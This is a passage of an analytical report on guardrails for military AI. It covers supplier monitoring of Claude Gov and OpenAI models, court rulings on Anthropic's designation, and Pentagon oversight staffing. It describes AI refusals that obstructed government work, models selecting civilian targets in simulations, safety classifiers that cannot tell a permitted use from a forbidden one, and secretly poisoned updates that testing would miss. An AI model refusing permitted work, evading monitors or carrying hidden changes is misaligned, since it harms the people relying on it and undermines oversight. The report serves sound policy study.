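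Teaching people about the problem worked better, but did not solve it. One group had a short lesson on people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids, the mistakes this causes and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with the ordinary training. The lesson did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce.

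Feeling responsible may help people catch machine errors. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable in the experiment, it made no significant difference. The pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more conscientious to begin with. So naming an accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, may not by itself change how carefully that person checks.

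Software design can also encourage checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 research review that found the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is a reason to show the reviewer of a target list the latest image and the date of each record rather than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence. Showing the system's test results may also help, since the cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in testing.

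Hawley bases his recommendations on experience with Patriot, not on controlled trials. He wants crews to learn when to trust the system by working through difficult cases instead of repeating drills with the same right response every time. After 2003, the Army added situations like the two accidents to its training and taught crews how to question the system's identification of an object. But it did not make the training much longer, and crews still changed jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

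Armed forces could test their reviewers by planting known errors in practice target lists and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services already do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

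## Whether a supplier's limits hold after delivery, and whether they endanger operations

People who review a machine's recommendations will miss some of its errors. A supplier's limits might prevent a few of those errors if they still work when the model runs on a military network. The Pentagon worries that such limits could stop a lawful mission. Whether the limits keep working and whether they could stop a mission both depend on what the supplier can see, change or block after it hands over the model.

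### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

The best evidence concerns Claude Gov, because Anthropic described it in sworn statements that the government did not rebut. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that looks for harmful use in real time and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

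On Claude Gov, the real-time software only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block a request or change a reply, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts.

The model's weights are also fixed on delivery, so it cannot change or degrade by itself. Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To make Claude Gov behave differently, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it.

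That leaves the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". Suppose a military office broke the contract by connecting Claude Gov to an armed drone and letting it choose targets. The monitor might give those prompts a high score, but Anthropic would not see it. The company would have to learn of the breach from the Pentagon, a whistleblower or the press. It could then protest, sue or refuse to supply the next version, but the current one would keep working.

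This lack of visibility also weakens some of the evidence about the limits. Amodei knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation, but a company that can't see prompts learns of an obstruction only if a customer complains. Likewise, the absence of reported violations is weak evidence that none occurred.

### What OpenAI claims to control

OpenAI says it is in a much stronger position on classified networks. It says it can update the classifiers in its safety stack there, which lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that its security-cleared staff are also involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

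| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the description | Undisputed evidence in court | OpenAI's public statement |
| Monitoring | Scores prompts but cannot step in | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the company can see | Neither prompts nor scores | Enough to check its red lines, OpenAI says |
| Changing the safeguards after delivery | Only by supplying a new model | At OpenAI's discretion |
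| Response to a broken contract | Protest, sue or withhold new versions | End the contract |

The difference depends on who runs the safety software on the remote servers and who can read its output. Remote servers alone don't explain it, since Claude Gov also reached the Pentagon through cloud providers and other partners.

Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff on February 27. The California court's summary of the memo includes no technical argument for the phrase, and he was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself. But there are independent reasons to doubt that OpenAI's arrangement could enforce all of its red lines.

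A classifier reads text, and the same text can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. For example, software might send a model a photograph of four vehicles with a prompt to identify which one is an air defense launcher. The answer might go into an analyst's report, or it might select the target for a drone that is waiting to fire. The classifier could distinguish these uses only if it had information about what happens to the answer.

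OpenAI's argument that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device is also only partly right. A drone needs one if its link is jammed, but with a working link it could send a photograph to a server and receive a target seconds later, without any person reading the reply. Planning software on a server could also assign targets to weapons that then fly on their own. In both cases, the protection would have to come from the contract or the classifiers.

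Human review has limits too. Suppose users send 50,000 requests a day, five of which break the rules, and a classifier flags four of those five along with 1 percent of the harmless requests. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 504 flagged requests would be a real violation. At ten minutes each, checking one day's flagged requests would take 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. A cleared employee who found a violation would also have to keep it secret from anyone without clearance, which may include colleagues who could judge it better.

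Little evidence has appeared since February to settle the matter, and the government blacked out the contract's section on oversight. Google's employees worried about the lack of an outside connection, which cleared staff working inside the network could get around. But no public account shows what OpenAI's staff see there or whether they have ever stopped a forbidden use.

If OpenAI has full discretion over its safety stack, it may also have the kind of control over a deployed system that the White House's June memorandum is meant to prevent. Either the Pentagon has made an exception or OpenAI has less discretion in practice than its statement suggests.

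### How models behave in simulated targeting

If the developer cannot monitor the model or intervene after delivery, the only protection that stays with the model is its training. Researchers have tested whether ordinary models follow the law of war when the models themselves choose targets.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted as agents over several turns and chose targets for strikes. The study counted strikes on civilian objects and on "dual-use" ones, such as a power station that serves both a town and a military base. It also gave each strike a simulated number of civilian casualties to measure how much harm a model would accept.

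All three models chose some civilian objects, which the law of war forbids attacking. The study reported breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

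These results show that a developer's general safety training does not reliably teach a model the law of targeting. They are poor evidence of how often a military system would make such a choice today. The models were off-the-shelf versions that several newer generations have replaced, and Claude was not among them. No staff reviewed the targets, and no software checked them against a no-strike list. A model may also treat a simulation as a game and behave differently with a real target file.

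The rising casualty figures still raise a practical concern, because testing a model one question at a time would miss a tendency that develops over many turns. A staff that uses the same model throughout a long campaign would need to test it over long sequences of turns.

FitzGerald and colleagues counted how often models refused soldiers' questions, while this study looks for the opposite fault. A model that refused everything would never select a civilian target but would be useless to a targeting staff, while one that answered everything could score perfectly on refusals and still propose striking a clinic. A good test would count both errors on the same cases, perhaps by changing one fact at a time. The tester could present the same building once as an ammunition store and once as a clinic and see whether the model changes its recommendation.

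### How a supplier's limits could endanger an operation

The Pentagon objects that Claude might fail to do something lawful. It does not rely on the claim that Claude makes illegal recommendations. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. That could happen in several ways, and the evidence for each differs.

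In the memo behind the supply chain risk designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this. In a sworn statement of March 17, Michael still called such interference reasonably likely, but his statement a week later discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". In the Washington case, it also dropped the claim about changes after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

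A refusal in the middle of a task is a more realistic problem, because it has happened. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, lists the kinds of requests in the appeals court's record, including threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. In its California filings, the government cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

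None of these refusals, as described, involved autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. They seem to have come from training meant for models used by the general public. They show that a trained refusal can interfere with government work, but not that Anthropic's two disputed restrictions ever did.

How much a refusal matters depends on the task. An analyst who cannot get a summary can read the report, while a crew facing a missile may have no time for another method. Because Claude Gov is static, testers can measure how often it refuses before anyone relies on it. If it answers all 3,000 prompts in a realistic test, they can be 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate is below 0.1 percent. At 10,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to ten refusals daily, so an urgent task would need a backup.

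A new version of the model could also contain a hidden change, and the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" an update. Testing is a weaker defense against this. If a model misbehaves on only one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The danger applies to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon decides when to install an update.

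The last possibility is a disagreement about the contract while an operation is under way. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted press articles identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael named no attempt to stop the use, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

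A supplier with no off switch can still disrupt operations this way. If a contractor's lawyers think a use may breach the license, they might tell engineers to stop supporting it until someone settles the question. Clearer contract language would reduce this risk even if the restrictions stayed.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to apply section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read it as a law about covert acts. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

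Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in negotiations. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or being stubborn about contract terms. If it did, she reasoned, the secretary could use the law against any company he found too difficult to trust.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The secretary must consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees did not discuss such measures. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

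On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had not shown it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern. The government had also said it feared secret changes whatever the contract allowed, so signing would not have removed that fear.

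The government's conduct made its fear less believable to her. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that a deal was very close. In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. She objected to the punishment and the reasons for it, not to a change of supplier.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The appeals court in Washington applied section 4713, which defines the risk more broadly. The risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage a product, "maliciously" add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, and so spy on, block or disrupt its use.

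The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that other words in the same sentence, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress had bad motives in mind. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed. According to the National Law Review, they reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority considered this manipulation not just a risk but a "certainty", according to RedState.

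The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report in myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, the report says, because that case concerned a different law.

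The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit relied on the refusals, the dispute over the overseas operation, and Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough for the court that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, whether or not it had access to the deployed model.

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means, while Katsas wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The two courts can both be right because they describe different times. Anthropic can train the model to refuse before delivery, but can do nothing to it afterward. A trained refusal works only if the wording of a request reveals the forbidden purpose. The published facts do not settle whether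 Anthropic ever trained Claude Gov to refuse the two disputed uses.

The majority judges also worried about AI in general. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to the companies that have since replaced Anthropic on classified networks.

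The rest of the majority's reasoning relied largely on deference to the military. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job and that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had reasoned similarly in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war and thought the financial harm to one company was relatively contained.

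| Question | California court, section 3252 | Appeals court, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets hostile acts | No, only the effect on the product |
| What do the refusals show? | A problem with the commercial model that Anthropic helped fix | That built-in restrictions can stop government work |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
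| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The wording of the two laws explains the first two rows but not the disagreement about why the government acted. The difference in the cases' scope may partly explain that disagreement. Lin was also judging the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Those measures went far beyond protecting military systems, so they looked more like punishment. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to explain as a response to a refused contract term.

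Neither ruling shows how dangerous Anthropic's limits were in practice, and neither court found that Claude had caused an operation to fail. Lin decided that the facts did not fit one statute, and the appeals court decided that the Pentagon had enough reason to worry under another.

### Henderson's dissent

According to MeriTalk, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that Congress meant section 4713 to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Bloomberg Law, as quoted by PJ Media, wrongly named her as the author of the majority opinion, which Katsas wrote.

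She was mainly concerned about how the ruling would affect other companies. A contractor in a dispute with the Pentagon would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She could not accept that this was "the scenario the Congress had in mind".

Her point about openness matters for safety as well as for the law. If a supplier declares a restriction before the sale, the Pentagon can test for it, plan around it or buy something else. A commander may discover a hidden restriction only when it endangers an operation. A rule that treats hidden and declared restrictions alike as manipulation gives suppliers less reason to disclose them.

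The majority can reply that a declared restriction can still stop a lawful task, and that a warning doesn't help a crew that has no other tool. It can also note that Congress wrote "any person" in this law after writing "an adversary" in the earlier one, which suggests that Congress wanted a wider reach. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's words about the threats it was addressing support a different reading. This conflict between the text and the history is one reason the full court might want to hear the case.

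### How far the ruling reaches

The decision could affect suppliers that have never had a dispute with the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may turn a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

Almost every leading model has such restrictions. Anthropic, for example, has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. That would also seem to be manipulation by the majority's definition, although few officials would want a model without that restriction. OpenAI's safety stack would be an even clearer case, since the company says it can change its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon has consented to this, but the definition as the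 majority reads it has no exception for consent.

The law also requires the secretary, before excluding a supplier, to determine in writing that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This requirement could protect a company whose limits cause only minor trouble. But courts that defer to the secretary on the danger will probably defer on the remedy too, as the appeals court did when it upheld Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would be enough.

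For a commander who wants a dependable tool, the contract dispute may have drawn attention to the wrong limits. Anthropic's two restrictions were short, public and known in advance. The refusals in the court record came from general training. Nobody had negotiated over them, and an "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented them. The Pentagon could find such refusals by testing each model on real military tasks, and could have another model or a person take over when one occurs. It would need to do this for every supplier, including those that accepted all its terms.

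## Whether armed forces maintain their own guardrails

If the armed forces alone were responsible for their AI, people inside the Pentagon would have to do nearly all the work. They would write requirements for each system, test every supplier's model on real military tasks, and monitor how each system performs once troops use it.

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor, explains how the Pentagon divides this work. The Pentagon's AI office writes guidance and provides training, and the military services, commands and defense agencies apply the guidance to their own projects. The AI office's Responsible AI Division supports them. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring and to streamline rules that slow AI adoption.

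The guidance is based on six tenets that the deputy secretary of defense issued in May 2021 to put the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice. The examples in the table apply the tenets to the software that listed the clinic.

| Tenet | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Bodies and procedures for oversight | An office can order changes to the software |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback | Someone notices that converted buildings keep appearing on the list |
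| Product and acquisition life cycle | Risk management from design onward | The integrator plans for records that go out of date |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in the written requirements | The software must show the date of each record |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, companies and universities | An ally that found the same fault reports it |
| AI workforce | Recruiting and training the right people | Analysts know that a high score can come from old data |

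A 2022 plan broke the tenets into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices. Twenty-nine of the tasks were still incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

### The October 2026 audit

GAO surveyed ten components about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the components' answers in the most detail.

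| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the output after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does your guidance set up an oversight body, at least in part? | Nine yes |
| Does it set up oversight activities, at least in part? | Seven yes |

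A team that examines its system carefully will usually find risks, so the six that found some may be doing better than the four that found none. The first answer doesn't show whether anyone reduced the risks.

The answer about requirements is more worrying. A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. Contractors build to it, and testers test against it. If no requirement mentions the age of records, a contractor can leave the dates off the screen and the software will still pass its tests.

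If nobody monitors a system after deployment, each wrongly listed building looks like an isolated mistake. But some of the ten projects were at an early stage, as KJZZ notes, so the three officials who did not know about monitoring may not have decided on it yet.

Two military services described obstacles that would also affect targeting. The Marine Corps told GAO that tools for responsible AI were unavailable on classified systems, where most targeting takes place. The Air Force said it could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models.

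### What a sample of ten can show

GAO calls the survey "nongeneralizable", meaning that it does not show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Of the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, that would be between about 25 and nearly 250 whose officials don't know whether anyone will monitor them. Because the sample was not random, the uncertainty is even greater.

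The survey can show that a problem exists, because officials had little reason to make their own projects look worse than they were. That makes the four who said that none of their requirements matched the tenets easier to believe. The favorable answers deserve more caution, because a component can provide for an oversight body in its guidance without giving that body any work.

The components answered the survey between June 12 and August 14, 2025, about five months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "AI-first" memo, although GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026. The survey therefore cannot show whether the memo weakened oversight, and the gaps it found predate the memo.

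### Three people and a council without a charter

GAO's findings on staffing and coordination concern the whole Defense Department, so they don't depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten positions for responsible AI in its AI office, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being restructured.

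The components do most of the work of reviewing the 378 projects, so the three people don't have to do it all themselves. But the components need someone to consult, and officials told GAO that better access to expertise would help them. Some of the vacancies may be due to general downsizing. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, reports that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10 percent of the total, but the division's vacancy rate is much higher, at 70 percent.

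The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four components had problems that they thought colleagues in other components could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what the others had done.

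The council still has no charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, although the Department of Defense told it in the 2022 plan to adopt one. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the AI office's responsibilities were also poorly defined, because key directives were still drafts.

Frequent reorganization has made it harder to settle who does what. The AI office replaced an earlier AI center in 2022. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon reassigned it to the under secretary for research and engineering. By October 2026, Soldier Systems Daily (2026) had published an announcement from a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports Maven. This seems to be the AI office under a new name.

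GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email. As of October 22 it had carried out neither, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would, according to KJZZ. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two older recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes these as deciding which organizations handle which parts of AI collaboration and giving someone a deadline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce.

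These are modest requests. A charter may take only a few pages, and neither the charter nor seven more staff would give the division the power to stop a project. The Pentagon's agreement is weak evidence that it will act, because its own plan called for the charter four years earlier.

### The board that can waive requirements

Hegseth's January 2026 memo created the Barrier Removal Board under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive requirements that the Pentagon imposed on itself, but not those that Congress wrote into law.

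The Department of War lists the kinds of "blockers" Hegseth had in mind, including limits on data sharing, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and authorizations to operate. An authorization to operate is an official's approval to run a system on a military network after a security review. The board cannot waive the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons, but it could apparently waive a test that only Pentagon policy requires, such as a check of how targeting software handles old records. Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver procedure for autonomous weapons, and the memo does not explain how that procedure relates to the board's power to waive requirements.

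Such a board can do useful work. If the Army has already checked a program's security, the Navy may gain little by spending months on the same review, and the memo encourages offices to accept each other's approvals. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the rush to adopt AI but consider the removal of many internal barriers long overdue. They argue that the Pentagon has neglected the next step of building up the staff, policies and facilities to evaluate what it adopts.

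No public record appears to show what the board has waived. The Defense Department must tell Congress about waivers of Directive 3000.09, but this duty does not cover target-list software. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board has mostly removed duplicate paperwork or has also skipped useful tests.

The board's place in the organization is another concern because the Responsible AI Division has been part of Michael's organization since the AI office moved in August 2025. To oppose a waiver, the division's staff would have to object to a decision made under their superior's authority. Michael also receives monthly reports on how fast the Pentagon's priority AI projects are moving. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact" but no separate measure of errors, although the AI office could include errors under mission impact.

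### Thirty days for a new model

The memo also makes its 30-day target for deploying new models a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier's ability to deliver quickly can affect whether it wins a contract. Hegseth argues that models are improving fast and troops should not have to use versions that are months or years old. This is partly a safety argument, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces.

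The pace creates a lot of testing work, however. If four developers each released a new model every three months, testers would face 16 new models a year, or about one every 23 days. If the armed forces tested each model separately for 20 different jobs, they would need 320 evaluations a year. Automated tests could handle many of these, but someone would still have to update the test cases and investigate failures.

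Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing the evaluation could defeat its purpose, because if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and find ways around it. The White House's June memorandum lists assurance (ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable) among its four pillars. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, it assigns no office responsibility for assurance and directs no money to it. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, they report, so removing barriers evidently did not eliminate every cause of delay.

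A less risky way to meet the 30-day deadline would be to release the new model first for tasks such as summarizing public documents, and keep the old one for target lists until testing is finished. The memo's deadline doesn't distinguish between such uses, but the memo doesn't seem to rule out this approach.

### The case that delay is itself a risk

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that bureaucratic caution can get troops killed. Lopez quotes him in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* as saying that barriers such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks". In a November 2025 speech, he said he intended "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, he would accept more flawed purchases if troops got good equipment sooner.

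The Pentagon's record gives him some support. In 2025, GAO found that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. Investigators can often identify the flaw when a defective system kills someone, but they don't write accident reports attributing soldiers' deaths to delay when a useful system is still in testing.

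Both kinds of loss belong in the same calculation. On average, a test saves lives if:

chance of finding a serious fault × deaths the fault would cause > months of delay × lives the system would save each month

Suppose a new tool would save two soldiers a month and testing it takes three months, so six soldiers die because of the delay. If there is a 10 percent chance that the test reveals a fault that would have killed 100 people, testing saves ten lives on average and is worth the wait. If the chance is 5 percent, testing saves only five, and the Pentagon would do better to skip it.

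This supports Hegseth's view that no test is worth any amount of delay. It also shows why a general preference for speed is risky. Delaying a tool that saves few lives in peacetime does little harm, unless a war starts before it is ready. Yet Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which makes every delay look very harmful. The chance of a serious fault is also hard to estimate without testing, so someone who wants to skip a test can easily assume the chance is low.

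The calculation should include civilians as well as soldiers. In the clinic example, the tool would help the attacking force, but most of the harm from a fault would fall on patients, who have no influence on how quickly the other side tests its software.

Better testing can also take less time. In its December 2025 report, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers early, test in repeated small rounds and keep collecting feedback from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for agreements on regular user feedback. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point to Military Times, saying responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". For example, software that lists a clinic as a storehouse can lead to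 a strike that kills patients and wastes a missile.

In a January speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI more narrowly, as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. The AI office must align existing policy with his memo, so the 2021 tenets on monitoring, training and written requirements may change.

### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

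The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The services have their own testers, but the services and their contractors usually want a program to succeed. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said an outside office is needed "to keep people honest", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

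In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives the reason that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the delivery of good systems. He expected to save $300 million a year. GAO reviewed the results in June 2026, and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports its main figures:

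| | Before the cut | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30, as ordered |
| Weapons programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

By September 2025 staffing had recovered to 45. Many of the 126 positions before the cut were empty, so the office lost fewer people than the fall from 126 suggests. An official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians just before the cut. By that count, the workload rose from about three programs per person to nearly four. But the office also lost its contractors, so the increase was probably larger.

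Some programs left the list because the military had finished testing them, others because it had canceled or merged them, and others because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Staff told GAO that they now handled more programs, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Jamming is a common way to defeat a drone, so this gap could matter for autonomous weapons. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case of this. Its figures also cover all kinds of weapons, not just those that use AI.

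It has also become harder for outsiders to check the office's work. By August 2026 it had removed its annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Pentagon access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of US weaknesses. That fear is reasonable, since AI is good at assembling scattered facts, but the Pentagon could have withheld sensitive details and kept publishing the main findings. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to explain the decision, which critics say breaks a legal duty to publish the reports.

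The Pentagon has also moved to reduce its work on civilian protection. Under a plan adopted in 2022, it created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and specialist positions at the commands that direct operations. The specialists' tasks included helping staffs understand where civilians live and work, and passing on lessons from earlier strikes. In March 2025, the press reported that the Pentagon planned to close the center. Hegseth could not abolish it alone because Congress had required it by law, but that requirement did not guarantee the center enough staff.

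Losing civilian protection specialists may matter more for target lists than losing weapons testers. Testers can establish that a missile hits its coordinates and that the software matches records with images correctly, but civilian protection specialists are more likely to know that a charity has opened a clinic in a former storehouse, or to have the charity's phone number.

### Britain's named officers

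Britain has tried to make responsibility clearer by assigning it to particular people. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) is a directive on "dependable" AI for the ministry and the armed forces. It instructs defense organizations to identify the AI they use, develop or plan to use, and to work with a Responsible AI Senior Officer on assigning roles. It carries more weight than the American tenets, which are only guidance.

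By late 2025, every major organization in the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed an officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. A newer handbook gives developers and suppliers more detailed guidance. It covers a system's whole life because the risks change over time, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

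Britain also consults outsiders. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that its AI ethics panel was still meeting in December 2025. Its members included university researchers and Richard Moyes, whose organization, Article 36, campaigns for limits on weapons. Such a panel can raise objections that officials might miss or prefer to avoid, but it only advises.

Britain and the United States have both given people formal responsibility for AI. According to GAO, one of the first tasks the Pentagon completed under its 2022 plan was to have components designate or hire their own responsible AI leads, but the council those leads belonged to stopped meeting for months. A British officer could have similar trouble if the job came with too little time, staff or authority to delay a project.

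There is little evidence of how JSP 936 works in practice. The main source is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report from the senior officers. It is good evidence that the ministry filled the positions, but weak evidence that the officers have made any system safer. No independent audit comparable to GAO's appears to be public. The second part of the directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was also not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for developers of military AI. An auditor could learn more by counting the projects the officers have changed, delayed or stopped, and checking whether anyone updates the data those systems use.

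## Who answers when a guardrail fails

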